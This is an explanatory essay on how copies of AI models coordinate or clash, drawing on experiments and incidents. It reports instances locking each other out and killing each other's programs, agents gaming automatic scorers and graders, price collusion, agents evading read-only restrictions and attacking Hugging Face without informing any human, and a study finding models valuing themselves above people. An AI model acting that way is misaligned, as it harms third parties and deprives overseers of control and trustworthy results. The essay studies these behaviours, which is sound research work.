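Suppose an owner tells one engineer to rewrite a server program in three programming languages, Rust, Go and TypeScript, although the server can run only one version. The engineer would notice the contradiction and ask which language the owner wants. If three instances of a model act as one agent, they should do the same when each receives one of the three instructions.

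### Three copies with conflicting instructions

Anthropic put three instances of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines. A fourth machine ran a server program written in Python, and each instance had to port that program to a different language from the other two. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Each episode lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

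Every model soon assumed that somebody was obstructing it on purpose. The instances began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own, for instance by locking each other out of the server and shutting down each other's programs. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

- Force: one instance took away the others' access.
- Passivity: all but one instance gave up.
- Truce: all three agreed on a way to end the conflict.
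- Not settled: the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended, and dozens were still unsettled after four hours. *When Agents Fight* (2026), a post by Hyrax, which sells code-checking software, says 61% of Sonnet 4.6 episodes and 60% of Opus 4.6 episodes ended by force. Those figures presumably come from Anthropic's chart.

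The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because Anthropic counted as truces some episodes in which an instance first locked the others out, then reversed this and negotiated. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated and may resort to force sooner.

In many truces, the instances apologized, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to decide. The single engineer would have done roughly the same, but without fighting first. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the instances instead held a tournament to see which language made the program run best. One Rust instance supported the tournament because it expected Rust to win, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript instances accepted the result and dropped their own instructions.

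*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) objects that such a truce fails two of the three users, because nobody consulted them. A faster program in Rust is no use to an owner who wanted Go because all the staff know it. The instances did end up acting together, but toward a goal they had chosen themselves.

Identical weights didn't stop the instances from treating their instructions as rival goals. Some of the fighting came from ignorance about the others. Instances that recognized the others as following conflicting orders, rather than as hostile, were able to stop escalating. One Mythos Preview instance worried that locking the others out might harm "real colleagues", so it may not have realized it was dealing with copies of itself. To find out whether shared weights made it easier to stop fighting, Anthropic would have to compare these groups with groups of three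 different models, or tell the instances at the start that the others are copies.

It is also hard to infer from a truce how much an instance valued the other tasks. Let λ again be the value an instance puts on another's success, relative to 1 for its own. To keep things simple, take two instances. One would win a fight with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, and otherwise neither version survives. Fighting is then worth *p* + λ*q* to the first instance, and conceding is worth λ, so it should concede if

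λ > *p*/(1 − *q*).

If the two are evenly matched and half of all fights wreck both versions, *p* and *q* are both 1/4, and any λ above 1/3 is enough. If the fight would never end, *p* and *q* are zero, and any λ above zero is enough. An instance that makes peace may therefore care fairly little about the other's task. The Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 instances that fought for four hours without a winner either cared only about their own instructions or badly misjudged their chances.

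The researchers planted the contradiction and gave the instances full control of the server. Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the design, but the 98% figure doesn't measure how often such conflicts arise outside the laboratory or how they end there.

### Copies with different roles in one organization

Owners rarely give their agents flatly contradictory orders. They more often give them one overall aim and several roles. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared groups of this kind with a single instance of the same model. (The title of the April 2026 version had "are" in place of "can be".)

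The experiments use 12 tasks in which making money conflicts with behaving well. In ten, a consultancy writes a proposal for a client, in situations modelled on US enforcement cases. One client is a bank that wants more profit from its loans, and most of that profit comes from poorer households that keep extending their loans. In the other two tasks, a software team builds a program. One program recommends news articles, and misinformation attracts more readers. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treatment is expensive.

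The consultancies had managers, specialists and interns who emailed each other. In the software teams, project managers divided the work and programmers approved each other's changes. A language model scored the proposals for business value and for ethics, using the published principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. The software was measured directly, for example by the share of sepsis cases it missed.

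The table shows the average score of the organizations minus that of single instances, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two versions of Claude.

| Task | Opus 4.1: business | Opus 4.1: ethics | Opus 4.5: business | Opus 4.5: ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

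With Opus 4.1, the effect on the consultancies was very large, with an ethics gap of 2.92 points on the original seven-point scale. About a fifth of the gap comes from refusals, because an instance that refuses to write a proposal gets a perfect ethics score, and single instances refused more often. Without the refusals, the gap is 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them also judged the organizations' work less ethical, by 0.38 to 0.72.

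The size of the gap varied by model. It nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5 in two of the three settings, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both arrangements, and GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to format their emails properly.

Shen and colleagues blame the division of the task and poor coordination. In the transcripts, consultancy agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, just did their work. Colleagues ignored the concerned agents' emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent that had built a balanced way of ranking articles approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation without mentioning that the two conflicted.

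Playing a role can't be the whole explanation, because the single instance also received the list of roles and had to simulate a discussion between them. But unlike the single instance, the organizations had members with separate contexts and narrow assignments, who could bypass anyone who objected. If three specialists each independently object to a project half the time, all three will object only one time in eight, so a group that drops objectors will usually find somebody willing to do the work.

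Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, varying who could email whom and the mix of specialists and generalists. The gap didn't depend strongly on structure. If narrow roles were the main cause, organizations with more specialists should have done noticeably worse. Opus 4.5 also showed hardly any gap in consultancies with the same kinds of roles, so dividing roles can't be enough to cause one. Dividing roles probably weakens some ethical dispositions that training hasn't made robust.

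Losing a constraint left these organizations no less coherent. They pursued the client's goal more single-mindedly than one instance did, which made them look slightly more like the maximizers in the forecasts. A firm that used both single instances and organizations would be inconsistent, because it would trade profit against harm at very different rates depending on which it used.

Conflicting instructions did cause waste within a single organization. Shen and colleagues told some members of a consultancy to ignore ethics, left the others' prompts unchanged, and varied the proportions. For every mixed group, there was a group in which all or none of the members were told to ignore ethics that did better on one of the two scores and at least as well on the other. Like the two-department firm, a mixed group could have had more of one thing without giving up any of the other.

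### Copies that are too much alike

Copies given the same instructions can have the opposite problem and make the same choices. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 instances started work at the same moment, and 18 gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name. In a writing workshop, several instances in several runs gave their first story the same title, though nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, more than half the members chose either a program that draws images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. Members could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

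Agents that act alike can waste a lot of effort. Anthropic had agents that could not coordinate directly submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. They all decided to keep repeating their requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

Agents can act identically without acting as one agent, as Anthropic's agents did in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player in this game gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Two copies that always make the same choice can only get 3 each or 1 each, and one agent controlling both would choose 3. Anthropic's agents could talk and all settled on the same strategy, but they then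 defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards. To do better, each would have had to care about the others' points or realize that the others would do whatever it did.

In a pricing experiment, separate instances acted as one even though their instructions gave them no common goal. Between three and eight instances sold the same product, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they matched each other's public prices to the penny. Human sellers sometimes collude too, so shared weights may not be the reason the instances did. But the experiment shows that an owner can't rely on separate goals to keep copies competing.

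Anthropic says people would act in more varied ways in the same situation. It did not test this with people, but there is evidence for it elsewhere, such as the insurance underwriters whose premiums for the same customer typically differed by 55%.

Whether errors are correlated matters even when the average number of errors is the same. Suppose each of 30 decision-makers has a 10% chance of making a certain mistake. On average three of them make it, whether or not their errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, the chance that more than half make the mistake is about four in a billion. If all 30 always decide alike, the chance is 10%. Similarly, a bank whose 30 loan officers err independently will make a few bad loans every year, while a bank whose officers all decide alike may have nine good years and then lose most of its money in the tenth.

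Copies of one model also gain less from checking each other's work. An independent colleague has a 90% chance of not making the same mistake, and so may catch it, while an exact copy that reads the same file will approve it every time. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because their contexts will differ and not all of them will be Claude.

The shared branch name and the fight over the server probably both happened because copies with similar contexts tend to do the same thing, and copies with opposed instructions use the same tactics against each other.

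### What averaging over copies can remove

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used the randomness in models' answers to divide the errors into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the scatter of its answers around their own average. For squared errors,

error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is defined as variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model is wrong in the same way every time, and 1 if its answers are right on average but scattered.

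Suppose the right price for something is $100, and instances of one model give prices that average $110 with a standard deviation of $10. The squared bias and the variance are both 100, so the average squared error is 200 and the error-incoherence is 0.5. If the owner averages the answers of four instances, their random deviations partly cancel, and the variance falls from 100 to 25. The squared bias stays at 100 because every answer contains the same $10 overestimate. The error therefore falls to 125 and the error-incoherence to 0.2. The average of a million instances would be very close to $110.

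Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with OpenAI's o4-mini. They collected 320 answers to each question in GPQA, a difficult science test, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias didn't change. They warn that averaging is often impractical when a model acts in the world, because it can't repeat an irreversible action and average the results.

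In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Their main finding was that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Longer tasks are usually harder, but difficulty didn't fully explain the result. Among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning than usual had more scattered errors than those with shorter reasoning, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

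The effect of model size was mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger versions reduced their bias faster than their variance, which means they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

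The result about length suggests that copies in an AI collective that start with identical contexts will act less alike as they work. This may explain why so many instances picked the same branch name in their first few minutes, while errors on long tasks vary. This explanation is only a guess, because the two experiments used different models and measured different things.

### Why scattered errors are not the same as conflicting goals

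Hägele and colleagues present their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that their measure has little to do with the pursuit of goals.

One reason is that error-incoherence is a ratio, the share of a model's error that comes from variance. The essay's example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It is rarely wrong, but it counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. A very capable system with a harmful goal could get the same score. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent.

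One commenter pointed out that randomness can also serve a goal. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, and identical instances with no labels to tell them apart do best to choose their tasks at random. Their actions would then vary between runs even when they are pursuing their goal well.

Another commenter defended the paper by arguing that a model with the wrong goal and great skill at achieving it should err in the same direction every time, so scattered errors are at least weak evidence against that combination. The essayist replied that a deceptive model would seem friendly while being measured. That is a fair point about deception, but it does not answer the defence for models that do not detect that they are being measured.

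In a reply, the paper's team accepted part of the criticism and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the paper studies. The revised paper replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence".

The measure is also limited for organizations because it misses contradictions between instances that are each consistent. Suppose the instance in department A always approves safety measures at $5 million per accident averted, and the instance in department B always rejects them at $1 million. All the error is then bias and the error-incoherence is zero, yet the firm's decisions contradict each other as badly as before. Hägele and colleagues compare repeated answers to the same question, but a test for consistent goals has to compare answers to different questions.

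### Whether larger models have consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) sampled language models' preferences independently of each other, then compared answers to different questions to see whether utility functions could describe them. For example, a model that prefers saving a forest to saving a museum, and a museum to a bridge, should also prefer the forest to the bridge. They found that the preferences were highly consistent, and more so in larger models. Some were unwelcome, including cases in which a model valued itself above people.

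This finding is the best evidence so far that shared weights could give copies of a model shared aims. If a model's preferences are consistent when nobody has given it a role, they presumably come from its weights, which are the same in every copy. The finding also conflicts with the 2023 survey in which people rated more intelligent systems as less coherent.

Preferences can be consistent on average, though, and still vary a lot from one answer to the next. Suppose a model prefers the forest to the museum in 70% of samples, and its other averages fit the same ranking. A utility function can describe the averages well, but if two departments each ask one instance once, the instances will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Hägele and colleagues found such variation when they repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected and it responded differently in nearly every sample.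 An owner could reduce this disagreement by having each department ask several times and average the answers.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell challenge the claim that models' preferences are stable. If a model's preferences depend on how somebody words the question, two departments in an AI firm may act on different preferences just because their managers write differently.

Even stable preferences may not determine what an instance does on a task. Training presumably gives a model no strong opinion on whether a server should be written in Rust or Go, so instances follow their instructions, and copies with different instructions can clash over the language while agreeing about nearly everything else. Training does give Claude models opinions about predatory lending, but in Shen and colleagues' consultancies, these opinions affected Opus 4.1's proposals much less when the work was divided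 among several instances. Researchers could test whether roles change instances' goals by assigning them different roles and then asking all of them to choose between the same pairs of outcomes. If each instance's choices fit a utility function but no single function fits the choices of all the instances, the roles have given the copies different goals.

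## Reports of large agent groups in real use

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents, nearly all copies of one OpenAI model, worked together for several days although nobody had asked them to. The incident shows what such a group can do, but without a comparison group, it cannot show whether the agents cooperated because they shared weights. Most other reports of large agent groups have the same limitation.

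### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program using one specified security flaw, and meant them to work alone. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some noticed that they could leave each other messages in a shared storage system. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

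These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but could remove confidential details from what they published. They did not try to confirm the claims in OpenAI's own report.

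Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used instances of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. This is a weakness because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, while the other 95% ran on an internal research model. The researchers warn that their AI readers made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

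### A common aim and a false belief

The agents with impossible tasks were all looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them. Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had got its answer, so according to Wijk and colleagues any of them could have received a perfect score by submitting it. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check this, so they spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. Most of those who joined the attack did so to learn more about the scorer.

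A single agent with the same false belief might have done much the same, so the mistake doesn't make the group incoherent. The mistake was also hard to correct, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer and it couldn't tell the others what had happened. Imas and colleagues also describe the incident as coordination around false shared beliefs. Identical weights may have made the agents more likely to misread the paper in the same way, but the agents were also reading each other's messages, so one agent's mistake could spread to hundreds of others even without shared weights.

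Imitation probably played a part too. After an agent confirmed a first success against Hugging Face, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. Wijk and colleagues had their AI readers classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
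| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The classification had no category for imitation, and nobody checked it in detail. But agents often joined work that others had started, without much thought about whether it would help with their own task. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its instructions and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The shared belief explains what the agents were looking for, but imitation better explains why hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face within hours.

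No single leader directed all this. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, but it was not a main coordinator of the attack. It hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in its test, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks in order to get information for the others. This looks like strong evidence that the copies had a common goal, but an agent with little chance of passing gives up little. Let λ again be the value an agent puts on another's success, relative to 1 for its own. Suppose it has a probability *p* of passing, the experiment would destroy that chance, and the information would let *B* other agents pass. It should run the experiment if

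λ > *p*/*B*.

If *B* is 3, an agent with a 1% chance of passing should volunteer when λ is above 1/300, and one with a 60% chance should volunteer when λ is above 1/5.

Many volunteers were closer to the first case. Some had almost used up their budgets, and others had already seen an answer in a way they thought would disqualify them. One of these concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Coordinating agents told recruiters to look for members with little budget left, which is how a single decision-maker would choose whom to sacrifice. But an agent that had invented one of these experiments withdrew its own version minutes before submitting because it thought the risk to its task was too high. Another promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours, and apparently went ahead only after a colleague pressed it to keep its word. The agents cared about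 the group to some extent, but they distinguished their own tasks from everyone else's.

The agents also had ordinary communication problems. They developed rules for reserving shared files and vetoing plans, and often followed them. But one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, and another found that someone had changed its files after it had told everyone to leave them alone. Having identical weights did not help the agents identify who had sent a message. After one accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. Even then, one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

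### What the other agents did

About 500 of the agents on the board did not join the attack. Most of them probably weren't running at the time, since over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it. Refusals were rare. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out. Another kept taking part but refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed.

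None of the agents told a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job or saw no easy way to do it, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead.

The largest group of non-participants never used the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the lowest number that fits "tens of thousands", the 1,200 were 6% of them. Most of the 1,200 had also looked for a way around an impossible task, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what copies of the model do with tasks they can complete.

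Training is another possible cause. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports, based on interviews with Noam Brown, that OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to achieve objectives together. Agents trained this way might join a group of agents with different weights as readily as a group of copies. The few GPT-5.6 Sol agents did work with agents that had different weights, but their training may have been similar.

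A similar incident had happened in June. Clark's *Import AI 472* describes how agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's wrote 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, although OpenAI had meant to give them read-only internet access. They asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. So copies can pool information on a large scale without being told to, at least when it helps them pass a test.

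### Cheats and protesters with the same weights

Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematics problems, ranging from simple ones to open conjectures. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that all the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and received a prompt forbidding them to cheat. The agents could post on a public board, message each other privately and read every accepted solution in a shared library.

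The group had solved 37 problems after 57 minutes, when one agent found a way to get worthless proofs past the automatic grader. The trick spread mainly through the library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. DeepMind sorted the agents into four kinds:

- 9% used the trick and ignored the prompt.
- 5% hesitated at first, then used it too.
- 24% refused to use it and protested.
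- 62% never noticed it.

Of the 38 agents that knew about the trick, 14 used it and 24 protested. They had the same weights and the same rule against cheating, so the difference must have come from the rest of their contexts or from chance. This split is clearer evidence than the Hugging Face incident that copies of a model can respond to the same choice in opposite ways.

Context seems to explain the behavior of at least the agents that changed their minds about cheating. A problem left the pool once the grader accepted a solution, so honest agents kept losing work to cheats. Some also saw worthless proofs pass and decided that the threat of punishment was a bluff. An agent that only wanted the problems solved properly would have no reason to submit a fake proof after losing a race to one, but an agent that wanted the credit for itself would. The run therefore fits the idea that copies can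 become rivals because each has a goal about itself.

The protesting agents filed bug reports, proposed repairs to the grader and warned their colleagues. One refused to prove theorems until somebody restored fair rules, and another posted on the public board, "This conference is a sham!" These efforts failed because nobody was watching the feedback channel and the agents could not remove false proofs. Some agents that had used the trick also told the organizers how to fix it, so even a single instance could act inconsistently.

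The proportions come from one run, in which the agents influenced each other, so they shouldn't be read as the model's fixed rates of honesty and cheating. At least one protester also suspected that the run was a test of its behaviour. But a trick can spread even if few agents cheat. If five agents discover a trick independently and each has a 37% chance of using it, as in this run, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will use it and put the result in the library.

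Different incentives may explain why protest was common among the Gemini agents and almost absent among those running OpenAI's internal model, so the difference is weak evidence that Gemini is more honest. At Hugging Face, a successful trick would have helped every agent. In DeepMind's run, each fake proof took away a problem that other agents were trying to solve, which gave honest agents a personal reason to object. Repeating DeepMind's run with solved problems left in the pool would show how much of the protest depended on this rivalry.

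### Where large groups have succeeded

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the OpenAI researcher, gives the total as 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. Each agent's share was 13 million tokens, an average of about 41 a second. A typical context window holds only a small fraction of those 13 million tokens, so the agents presumably had to work from notes and summaries, even of their own earlier thoughts.

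Brown told Patel that using many agents is less efficient than letting one agent think for longer, because no single agent has all the context. The advantage of using many is speed, since nobody wants to wait years for one agent to finish. He also said that there isn't yet very good science on groups of this size. According to 许's summary of the interview, *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, Brown described agents that divided the work, checked it and formed hierarchies by themselves, but still lost effort to repeated work and messaging. Without a run by one agent, or by 10,000 agents that couldn't communicate, we can't tell how much the coordination contributed to the achievement.

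*Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes which arrangements of agents work at Cognition, which makes the commercial coding agent Devin. In 2025 Yan had advised most people not to build groups of agents, because each agent makes small unstated decisions as it writes, about style or how to handle unusual cases, and those decisions conflict when several agents write at once. By April 2026 he thought groups could work if only one agent wrote and the others gave advice.

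Cognition reports success with having a second agent review Devin's code. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes, and about 58% of them are severe. It works best when it hasn't seen the writing agent's context. Yan says this is because a reviewer without the original instructions is freer to question them, and because models make poorer decisions as their contexts fill up. Dividing information can therefore help a group, and giving every instance all of it might make each one worse. The figures don't include results for a reviewer with the full context or for one built on a different model, so they can't establish how much the separation contributes.

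Combining models with different weights can also help. Cognition lets one model ask another for advice, and Yan says pairing Claude with GPT models this way produced real gains in difficult cases, because some models are better at finding faults and others at writing tests. The arrangement worked badly when a weaker model had to ask a stronger one, because the weaker model often misjudged when it needed help or what to ask.

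Cognition has also had some success with a manager that divides a large job among several copies of Devin. At first the managers gave overly detailed orders about code they had little context on, and wrote as if the workers could see everything they could. The workers didn't pass discoveries to each other unless Cognition made them. Yan attributes this to training that never required it. He dismisses groups in which agents negotiate freely as "mostly a distraction", though he wrote that five months before the Navier–Stokes announcement, and Cognition sells a more controlled kind of agent group.

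### Separable parts and automatic tests

Groups of agents have built a web browser with 200,000 lines of code and a compiler with 100,000, and have run over 10,000 rounds of improvements to a program that trains language models. Yan notes that each of these celebrated projects had a simple criterion of success that a computer could check. Most commercial software doesn't, because somebody has to judge whether customers will like it.

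The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, probably belongs with these projects. In July 2026, one engineer supervised about 50 workflows on the port. A port suits this arrangement because the old version defines what the new one should do, and engineers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results.

An automatic test can replace much communication. Fifty workers form 1,225 pairs, and any pair might make choices that don't fit together. If each worker can test the combined program after every change, it can find many of these conflicts without reading any other worker's context. The pairs of agents that Khatua and colleagues studied couldn't do this while they worked, because the test ran only after a tool had merged their changes.

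Separable parts, as in Simon's nearly decomposable systems, help by reducing the number of conflicts in the first place. Tests and separable parts can substitute for each other to some extent. A compiler's parts have to fit together closely, so its builders rely more on tests. A group that reviews unrelated documents can stay consistent with hardly any tests.

An automatic test keeps a group working towards whatever the test measures. DeepMind's agents had separate problems and a shared grader, and they did well until one found a flaw in the grader. The ExploitGym agents also had separate tasks and an automatic scorer, and hundreds of them worked together against the scorer. A bad test may coordinate a group as well as a good one does, but it doesn't serve the owner.

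It is too early to call either condition necessary. Companies announce the projects that worked, and few describe groups that had separable parts and good tests but failed anyway. For a fair comparison, researchers would give similar groups the same program to port, let only some run the tests as they work, and vary how closely the parts depend on each other.

### Why agents trained together may work apart

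Brown has called cooperation "a very difficult thing to train", according to Understanding AI. A small invented example shows how agents trained together can end up working separately even when they share weights and a reward.

Suppose two copies each produce 1 unit of work alone. Writing and reading updates takes a fifth of an agent's time, so a copy that does this while the other ignores it produces only 0.8. If both do it, they avoid repeating each other's work and produce 1.3 each. Let *p* be the probability that each copy, independently, tries to coordinate. The pair's average output is then

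2 − 0.4*p* + *p*².

Always coordinating gives an output of 2.6, compared with 2 for never coordinating, but output is below 2 for every *p* between 0 and 0.4. A training method that makes small changes and keeps the ones that raise the reward will start near zero and return to separate work, because a little coordination lowers output. Shared weights don't solve this, because both copies are already changing together.

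A developer can get past the dip by making updates take less effort, by temporarily rewarding them directly, or by starting with tasks that one agent can't do alone. In the last case, a copy that tries to coordinate gives up no output of its own. The ExploitGym agents with impossible tasks were in much the same position, since their time on the message board didn't take away from work that could have succeeded.
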